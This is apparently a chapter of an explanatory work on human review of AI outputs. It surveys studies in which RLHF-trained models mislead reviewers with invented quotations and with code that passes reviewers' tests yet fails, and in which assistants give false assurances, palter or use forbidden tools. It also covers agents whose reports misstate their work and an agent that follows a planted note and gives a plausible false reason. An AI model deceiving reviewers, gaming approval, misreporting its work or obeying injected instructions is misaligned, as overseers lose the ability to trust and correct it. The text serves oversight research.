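In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people. They trained two small models on signals that stood in for human approval, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five reviewers, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000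 tokens (word fragments). Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues found that approval rose after training in all three versions of their experiment, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the reviewers approved many more of its outputs after training.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
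|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how training can go wrong, compares the 9.4-point rise in approval with a 1.8-point fall in correctness. With the other reading signal, reviewers judged 58.5% of answers wrongly after training, a higher error rate than the 50% expected from random guessing.

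The reviewers put in as much effort as before, but the evidence in front of them had become more misleading. Those who checked answers used the full three minutes both times, and those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the later ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The model that answered questions supported wrong answers with invented quotations or with real ones chosen to fit. Its reviewers had the passage, but not enough time to find what the argument left out.

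The programs had changed in a similar way. Reviewers often began by looking for familiar mistakes, and the trained model made fewer of them. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, usually three to five simple ones. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

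When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the approval signal caused the problem, not training in general. For programming, though, the researchers had designed that signal themselves, rewarding programs for passing the two easiest tests because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The models had about seven billion parameters and are long out of date, so the percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for current systems.

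Later experiments found the same pattern in other tasks. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see product features that the customer could not. When customers simulated by a language model rated the assistant straight after the conversation, their ratings rose during training while the usefulness of the advice fell. In one experiment it fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. When customers rated the assistant only after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they chose had the resolution they wanted, ratings and usefulness rose together. The assistant could no longer earn a better rating by raising false hopes. In an online study with real people, the assistants trained on these later ratings also gave more useful advice.

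In a follow-up with the same kind of shopping assistant, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the assistant assured customers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted. Before training on customer satisfaction, it did so in 87.5% of cases where the product had the feature and 11.8% of cases where it did not. Afterwards the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%, so the likelihood ratio of such an assurance fell from 7.4 to 1.4. When the assistant had no information about the feature, assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's internal probabilities suggested that its claims had come to depend less on the facts, without the model becoming confused about them.

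*Machine Bullshit* also reports more paltering (misleading people with true statements) after training, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Checking each statement would not expose this, because the problem is what the assistant left out. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for visible outcomes in a search task, and the models' use of a forbidden tool rose from under 1% to nearly 100%. All these experiments used small models, and large commercial models may behave differently because their developers train them on many other signals.

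### Evidence chosen by an interested party

People who want an approval can select evidence to get it, without lying or hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly.

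Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since any given defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, despite knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

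The odds of guilt start at 3 to 7, so the judge needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3 to convict. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that provides exactly 7/3, because a more accurate one would incriminate fewer innocent people and so produce fewer convictions, and a less accurate one would never convince the judge to convict.

The evidence doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate overall. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, the judge is still right in 70, made up of the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 who are acquitted. The judge knows that half the convictions are wrong. But someone who hears only that a judge examined honest evidence and convicted might trust the verdict far more than the judge does.

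If a share p of items is sound and the reviewer approves an item only when it is at least t likely to be sound, someone who can freely design the evidence can get a share p/t of all items approved, provided that p is below t. With 60% of items sound and a reviewer who wants to be 90% sure, two thirds of all items can be approved, and a tenth of those approved will be unsound. If the reviewer wants to be 99% sure, the approved share falls to about 61%, nearly all of it sound. Stricter reviewers therefore get better evidence, as long as whoever designs it knows the standard in advance.

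If p is already above t, the reviewer would approve without seeing any evidence, so the interested party has nothing to gain by providing anything informative.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't conceal or distort a result once it is known, and that the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose. Both assumptions help the judge, but reviewers of AI work may have neither advantage. An agent that writes its own tests can pick ones that faulty code will often pass. A developer who decides what an outside evaluator may test can do the same. If the agent or developer can also run many tests and report only the favourable results, the reviewer has to judge what the missing results would have shown.

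### Can scepticism force disclosure?

Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's on product quality and warranties and Paul Milgrom's on good and bad news, gave a reason to think that withholding results would fail. Economists call the argument unravelling. Suppose a seller's product has a quality from 1 to 5, all equally common, and the seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but can't lie. If buyers assumed that silent sellers had average quality, 3, sellers of 4s and 5s would prove their quality to get a better price. Buyers would realise that the silent sellers' products were now 1s, 2s and 3s, with an average of 2, so sellers of 3s would speak up too. That would leave an average of 1.5, so sellers of 2s would follow. Only sellers of 1s would have nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers could infer that any silent seller had a 1.

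The argument assumes that the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses and knows that the sender has the information. It also assumes that disclosure is only a small burden on the sender, and that everyone knows which way the sender wants to influence the receiver. Finally, it assumes that the receiver interprets silence in the worst way and that the sender expects this.

Even if all these premises held, they would not help the judge, because the prosecutor reports everything. Being sceptical when someone stays silent can lead them to disclose results they already have, but it can't make them run a more revealing test.

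People are often not sceptical enough about what others withhold from them. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

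Jin and colleagues (2015) argued in an earlier version of the paper that this failure explains why businesses voluntarily disclose so much less about their products than the theory predicts. A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

The premises hold only partly for people who review AI work. A reviewer often doesn't know that a piece of evidence exists. Someone reading a pull request may know that the agent ran a test, but not that it ran the test six times and reported only the one pass. Innocent explanations for missing evidence also make it easier to hide a bad result. In the earlier example, where the pull request mentioned only passing results, a change with no reported result had a 56% chance of being sound. If the test server is also down a fifth of the time, regardless of the change's quality, that chance rises to 77%,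 and the reviewer has less reason to object.

Reviewers can verify evidence that comes from the project's own test system or another independent record. A description supplied by the agent is much harder to verify, and Gong and colleagues found that such descriptions can claim changes that aren't in the code. If reviewers penalise omissions during training without checking what replaces them, they may teach a model to invent evidence, as the model in Wen's reading experiment did.

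An agent can disclose everything with little effort by attaching its entire log. But the unravelling argument assumes that the receiver can absorb what the sender discloses, and a reviewer can't absorb thousands of lines. The reviewer may therefore be no better informed than before, even though the agent has withheld nothing.

A company that wants its product approved has a clear interest in making the product look good. An agent's reasons for leaving something out are less clear. Its training may have favoured good impressions, or it may have been told to be brief. A reviewer who treated every omission as a sign of a fault would reject a lot of sound work.

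The assumption that reviewers are sceptical is probably the weakest premise. Users who approve 97% of permission requests can't be assuming the worst about everything a request omits. Jin's receivers needed repeated feedback, and AI reviewers seldom get any. Deliberately planted errors could provide some of that feedback if reviewers were told soon afterwards which ones they had approved and what the evidence had left out.

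Organisations can also make omissions easier to notice by deciding in advance what every approval request must contain. If each pull request has to list every run of a named set of tests, including the failures, a reviewer will notice a blank and can ask about it. The invoice prompt had no place for the source of the data in report.csv, so even a sceptical user would have seen no blank to ask about.

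## The model's own account: explanations, reports and stated confidence

A suspicious user in the invoice case could have asked the agent why the auditor needed report.csv. The agent might have replied that auditors like to check totals against the underlying rows. That would be a sensible reason to send the rows, but the agent had put them in the file because it was following instructions in a planted note.

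Reviewers often have little evidence except what a system writes about itself. It may explain an output, report on finished work or state how confident it is. Any of these accounts can be false, and reviewers may approve work as easily on a false account as on a true one.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) applies the term to chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before answering. Those steps are faithful to the extent they match the process that led to the answer. An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing. The reply about auditors was plausible but unfaithful. A faithful reply would have mentioned the vendor's note, and the user would presumably have refused the request.

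Readers seem unable to tell genuine explanations from unfaithful ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which each participant saw only genuine or only unfaithful explanations. The two groups rated the responses equally trustworthy.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a model guesses the answer to a maths problem and then writes out a valid proof, a reader who checks each step has good reason to accept the answer. Faithfulness matters more when the reviewer can't check the output directly, or when knowing the true reason would settle the decision, as in the invoice case. It also matters to anyone trying to predict what the system will do next.

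### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers can't directly observe a model's real reasons, so they give it one and check whether its explanation mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The faithfulness score is the share of these switches in which the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

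Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave two models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour A, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers. Anthropic researchers later tested models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

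Faithfulness varies with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the study used only one kind of hint. It also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it displays. Reviewers may not be able to read that reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of it, according to Palod and colleagues.

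Researchers can also test a model's reasoning without a hint, by inserting a mistake into it or cutting it short and then letting the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the altered or missing steps probably weren't producing it. They can also ask two questions that can't both have the answer yes, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. A model that answers yes to both, with a different argument each time, has probably fitted its reasons to the answer.

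Hint experiments show that written reasoning can leave out a decisive influence, but a model can follow a simple hint without writing out any steps, so they don't show that the reasoning is usually irrelevant. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that such reasoning may be highly informative despite being unfaithful in these tests. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve without written steps, those steps have to contain much of what produced the answer. The scores may also overstate how fully a model usually explains itself, if it recognises the test and gives a fuller explanation than usual.

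Checking a model's explanations can also create an incentive to omit factors. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied explanations that list the factors behind a decision and how much each one mattered. An auditor can test a factor by changing it and seeing whether the decision changes, but lacks the resources to test them all. If the auditor tests only the listed factors, omitting a factor, such as an applicant's sex, can hide its influence.

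The proposed remedy is to spend part of the same budget on testing factors whether or not the explanation lists them. Suppose a model gains one point by leaving out a factor and loses 20 if it is caught. If the chance that the auditor tests the factor anyway is more than 5%, the model loses points on average by leaving it out. In experiments, five language models didn't reliably work out such incentives for themselves, but they did follow them when the researchers spelled out the rule.

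### Reports of finished work

A coding agent usually ends a task with a message about what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with logs of the agents' actions. The logs recorded 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, from 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects, mostly with Claude Code.

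A typical report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A language model given only the report recovered roughly a fifth of the types of action in the log. Much of what the reports left out was surely harmless, since a reviewer doesn't need to know about every file an agent opened. Both figures were about the same whether or not a person later had to correct the agent's work, so a reviewer can't take a fuller report as a sign of better work.

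Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how closely the sequence of actions in each agent's report matched the plan it had written before or during the work, and subtracted how closely it matched the log. The reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more closely its report matched the plan relative to the log. So when something unexpected happens, the report may be least helpful to a reviewer trying to find out. The comparison used only six broad types of action, so it can't show which particular events the reports got wrong.

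Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, using a language model to check those that simple matching rules couldn't settle. A person then checked 99 of these claims against the logs and agreed with only 29 of the 66 that the model had marked as supported. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents' reports are false. The result is a reason for caution about having one model verify another's reports, though the model was checking only the harder claims.

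When a model submits work, it also implies that the work is finished. Jarmak describes a model that submitted work in every trial, although an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. Because it submitted work whether or not it had solved the task, a reviewer could not tell from a submission whether the work was sound.

An agent's statement that it has tested its work may be almost as uninformative. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten command-line agents. Once they had a complete solution, they tried to verify it 99.5% of the time, so knowing that an agent had run a check barely helped to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Many wrong solutions passed the checks. When a check signalled an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they had correctly found. A reviewer should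 therefore take an agent's report of a failure seriously and give much less weight to a report that everything passed.

Agents can also misreport simple facts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. In one session, the agent's running account listed three items as added to a restaurant order, and the participant believed it, although the basket on the website held only two.

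### Stated confidence

A system's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, a calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%.

Calibration alone doesn't make stated confidence useful. Suppose an agent makes 100 code changes, 50 easy and 50 hard. Of these, 80 are sound: 45 of the easy changes and 35 of the hard ones. The table shows three ways the agent might state its confidence.

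| | Easy changes (90% sound) | Hard changes (70% sound) | Average gap from the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same figure for all | 80% | 80% | 0 points overall |
| Calibrated for each group | 90% | 70% | 0 points |
| Overconfident | 99% | 90% | 14.5 points |

An agent that always gives 80% is calibrated over the whole batch, but a reviewer can't use the figure to decide which changes to check. If the figures are 90% and 70%, a reviewer who checks only the 70% group will examine half of the changes, including 15 of the 20 unsound ones. The overconfident figures separate the groups just as well, and a reviewer who has learned what they mean can use them the same way. But a reviewer who takes them at face value and checks only changes below 90% will check nothing.

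Even the best set of figures leaves five unsound changes in the 90% group, with nothing to distinguish them from the 45 sound ones. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

Language models often overstate their confidence, especially on subjects that need specialist knowledge, according to research by Xiong and colleagues that Palod and colleagues also cite. Developers can counter this in training by using a scoring rule that rewards honesty. One such rule, the Brier score, gives a penalty of (1 − p)² for a right answer stated with confidence p, and p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected penalty is

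q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average and stating 99% costs 0.29. But if the training signal is a reviewer's approval, and reviewers approve confident answers more often, the best policy is to state 100% every time.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested how people use such numbers. They gave 100 participants ten visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants working alone chose the right panel 24.6% of the time. An AI system got six of the ten puzzles right. Participants who saw its answers and the probability it gave to each option chose correctly 60.5% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than seeing the answers without the probabilities.

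Cohen and colleagues then tried a simple rule on the same data. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities was large, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This would have raised accuracy to 69.5%, so participants seem to have missed useful information in the probabilities. The rule still needs to be tested on new data, because the researchers applied it only to decisions participants had already made.

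### Do explanations help reviewers tell right from wrong?

A useful explanation would lead reviewers to accept more right outputs, fewer wrong ones, or both. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether it was right or wrong. This may mean only that the explanations made people more willing to agree in general.

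A Harvard-led team found a similar problem in real work (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*). In an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a global health challenge for the next stage. The evaluators worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

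The evaluators were in effect approving GPT-4's recommendations, so a false approval could mean rejecting a good entry. Those who saw recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those who worked alone. In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that the rationales increased compliance but did not improve quality compared with recommendations alone.

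*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a later version of the study, found that recommendations without rationales improved decisions compared with no AI, while recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who read a rationale were especially likely to follow mistaken advice to reject. In the earlier version, people given either kind of recommendation outperformed people working alone, so the comparison between explained recommendations and no AI is less certain than the finding that rationales added nothing.

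The overall rate of agreement with the AI would have hidden the problem. According to Okoone, a technology consultancy that summarised the 2026 results, evaluators agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time whether or not it gave a rationale, against 54% for those who hadn't seen its advice. The researchers could see a difference between advice with and without a rationale only because they could compare the evaluators' decisions with those of four human experts. The experts were giving opinions about early-stage ideas, and some of the entries they favoured may still fail.

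Palod and colleagues tested people who couldn't work out the answers themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with AI answers that were right half the time. Participants saw the answers alone or with one of four kinds of explanation, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The likelihood ratios below and the shares of wrong answers accepted follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

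| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 1.14 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 1.24 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 1.28 |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 1.38 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.44 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.19 with the answer alone, 0.54 with arguments on both sides and 0.58 with the full reasoning. The last two groups were therefore about equally good at telling answers apart, but those who read the full reasoning were more willing to accept answers. Each percentage comes from roughly 100 judgements and could easily be off by ten points. The table shows that none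 of the explanations made approval strong evidence that an answer was right. Even at a ratio of 1.44, approval raises an answer's chance of being right from 50% to only 59%.

A second model wrote the arguments for and against the answer afterwards, so they didn't describe how the first model had reached it. They may have helped because they gave people a reason to reject the answer as well as a reason to accept it, which they could do without being faithful to the first model's reasoning.

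Explanations can also make people feel surer without making them more accurate. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their average confidence at the same three stages, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81.

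In the larger puzzle study, participants who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% of those who saw probabilities. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the two groups saw answers from different AI systems, so the result is weaker evidence against explanations than the gap suggests. Cohen and colleagues first titled the paper *The Persuasion Paradox*. They dropped that title in August and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

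Medical studies disagree about whether experts benefit from a model's explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who received GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

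Part of that advantage may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, though this also removed cases where the format could have mattered most. When both were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time with or without the reasoning. In a third format, GPT-4 ranked five possible diagnoses and briefly justified each, and radiologists followed a wrong top choice 80% of the time.

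A study of skin disease in *Nature Medicine* had a different result. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that primary care clinicians did best when the AI gave a prediction without an explanation, and that wrong predictions mostly didn't mislead them. Non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Experts may need explanations less when they can judge the image themselves, but that doesn't explain why step-by-step reasoning seemed to help the radiologists.

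Explanations can also change which outputs people reject without making the rejections more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which participants read short biographies and an AI system predicted whether each biography's subject was a teacher or a professor. When the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she", participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the prediction, apparently because they suspected gender bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

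### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a way to reconcile such results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argued that people weigh the benefit of checking an AI's answer against the time, effort and skill it takes. In five studies, 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking sufficiently easier. The researchers suggest that some earlier studies found no benefit because their explanations didn't do this.

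The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. A reviewer will check an output if

q × h × L > c

where q is the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the output is wrong, h is the chance that a check would expose the fault, L is what approving a wrong output would cost the reviewer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose q is 20%, h is 75% and a mistake would cost the reviewer an hour. A check is then worth nine minutes, so the reviewer will skip one that takes 15. If an explanation points to the one line that matters and cuts the check to three minutes, the reviewer will do it.

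But the same explanation may make the output seem more likely to be right. If q drops to 4%, a check is worth only 1.8 minutes of the reviewer's time, so the reviewer will skip even the three-minute check. An explanation can therefore increase or reduce checking, depending on whether it shortens the check by more than it lowers the reviewer's doubt.

Fok and Weld similarly argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help a person and an AI together make better decisions than either would alone only if the explanations let the person verify the AI's answer. For example, an accurate explanation of which features influenced a prediction may still give the reader no way to check whether the prediction is right.

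Cohen's third experiment supports this account. Eighty people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that answered six of them correctly.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | AI mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
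| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Only the group with the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. SmarterArticles suggests this is because readers can compare a claim about an argument with the passage in front of them. To check a verbal description of a visual pattern, they have to translate the words back into shapes, and many don't do this.

The form of the explanation must matter too, because the expert explanations from Bansal's 2021 study covered the same kind of question but helped much less. Each group had only 20 people, and the two experiments used different tasks and models, so Cohen's results can't show exactly what made the language model's explanations easier to use. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

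The behavior of Lane's evaluators also fits this account. On objective criteria, which they could check against the entry, a rationale made no difference to how often they followed the AI. On subjective criteria, where there was little to check, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. In the mouse-tracking data, people who clicked more on the AI's advice to reject an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule that advice, particularly when it came with a rationale. They may have clicked more because they already had doubts, so this doesn't prove that reading the rationale changed their minds.

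Making AI work easier to check won't help if the reviewer has something to lose by finding a fault. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. Explanations that revealed a penalty for female or non-White borrowers made participants more likely to override the AI. But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate.

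Asking the model for more explanation may only produce more persuasion. A co-author of a study described by MIT Sloan concluded that GPT-4 tends to escalate its persuasion when users challenge it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that analysts mostly adopted whichever option their agent favoured. Reviewers get more help from sources they can open and contradictions they can see. Palod and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which sources and visible inconsistencies reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

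Making an agent's work easier to check doesn't guarantee that people will check it better. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to design a better display for people who check an agent's finished work. In a first study with 12 participants, the existing display of steps, summaries and screenshots was long and tiresome to read. Participants working with the agent got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. Another 12 people then tried three alternative displays. These participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

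The final design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a third study, also with 12 people, participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. They may have been more confident because checking an answer against a list feels thorough, even when the list doesn't cover the fault.

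This suggests that an agent asking for approval in a case like the invoice transfer should state that report.csv should contain only summary totals and show a preview of the file's first few rows beside that statement. The user could then spot the mismatch in seconds. A paragraph on why auditors need detailed data would make the request more convincing but no easier to check. The preview would have to come from software that reads the file itself, because an agent following the planted note could describe the rows as totals.

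## Rubber-stamping and how it differs from justified trust

A preview of report.csv would help only a user who looked at it. A high approval rate alone can't show whether people look, although critics of human review often cite high rates to support their suspicion that people don't.

Rubber-stamping means approving work without examining it, so that the approval hardly depends on whether the work is sound. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in AI systems, argues that someone who does little more than rubber-stamp provides no meaningful oversight, even if they are formally part of the decision.

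### What the approval depends on

A reviewer who approves the 97% of items that are sound and rejects the rest is basing every decision on the facts, even though the approval rate looks suspicious. If the system got worse and 6% of its work became unsound, this reviewer's approval rate would fall to 94%, while a reviewer who never read anything would go on approving as before.

A reviewer who approves an AI system's work without reading it is rubber-stamping, even if the system never makes errors, because the reviewer would have approved unsound work just as readily. People who use the work have good reason to trust it, but that reason is the system's record, and the approval adds nothing. An organisation may keep such a reviewer in case the system starts to fail, but the approvals would be worthless if it did. Past results can't reveal this weakness because the reviewer has never been given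 unsound work. Deliberately planting an error to see whether the reviewer catches it would reveal the weakness.

A reviewer who reads everything, like a user who studies every word of the invoice prompt, may still lack the decisive fact, and more attention won't supply it. For that kind of fault, their approval depends no more on whether the work is sound than a rubber-stamper's does. But if the screen showed the raw invoice rows, the careful reader would refuse and the rubber-stamper would still approve.

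Most people probably fall between these extremes, depending on the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests and let them choose several answers. About 48% reported reading requests carefully, 34% skimming them and 21% approving by default. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The same person may therefore rubber-stamp requests to read a file and examine requests to delete one.

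### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. A reviewer can examine an item and still show this bias by giving the machine's answer more weight than the evidence justifies.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested it on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list stating which were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw one with only one correct answer, for which the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. The teachers then graded the exercise themselves.

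When the existing grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if they believed a colleague had graded the work, and 1.58 points if they believed an AI had. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label widened this gap by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%. When the existing grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

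If these teachers had left the grade alone, the gap would have been 3 points, so most of them can't have been rubber-stamping. Many corrected the grade at least partly, but they corrected a harsh grade less when it came from a machine. Lack of evidence can't explain that difference, because the list made the fair grade easy to work out. Real grading is more ambiguous, and the effect there could be larger or smaller.

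Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people read strictness in an AI as competence. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grades, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague. The same article stresses that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some groups overlap.

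People also accept more wrong answers when rejecting them takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

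The extra step mainly made people less willing to reject any figure, correct or not, and didn't make them worse judges overall. According to the 2025 preprint of *Bias in the Loop*, those who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Permission prompts can have a similar imbalance, because approving takes one key press while refusing often means telling the agent what to do instead.

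In the preprint, catching errors also depended heavily on what participants knew. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of those that required knowing the rules for reporting emissions. They spent about the same time on wrong figures as on correct ones. Many errors may have been missed by people who looked carefully but didn't know what to look for.

### Delegation and earned trust

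Delegation means deciding in advance that the system may act without review. It may be unwise, but it doesn't produce approvals that look as if someone had examined the work. For example, a developer who lets an agent edit any file in a scratch folder has decided to allow edits there without judging each one.

In practice, rubber-stamping can be hard to distinguish from justified trust. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a small study in which 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Someone who clicks the button for that reason hasn't considered what they are permitting, even though the click looks like delegation. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect only fatigue.

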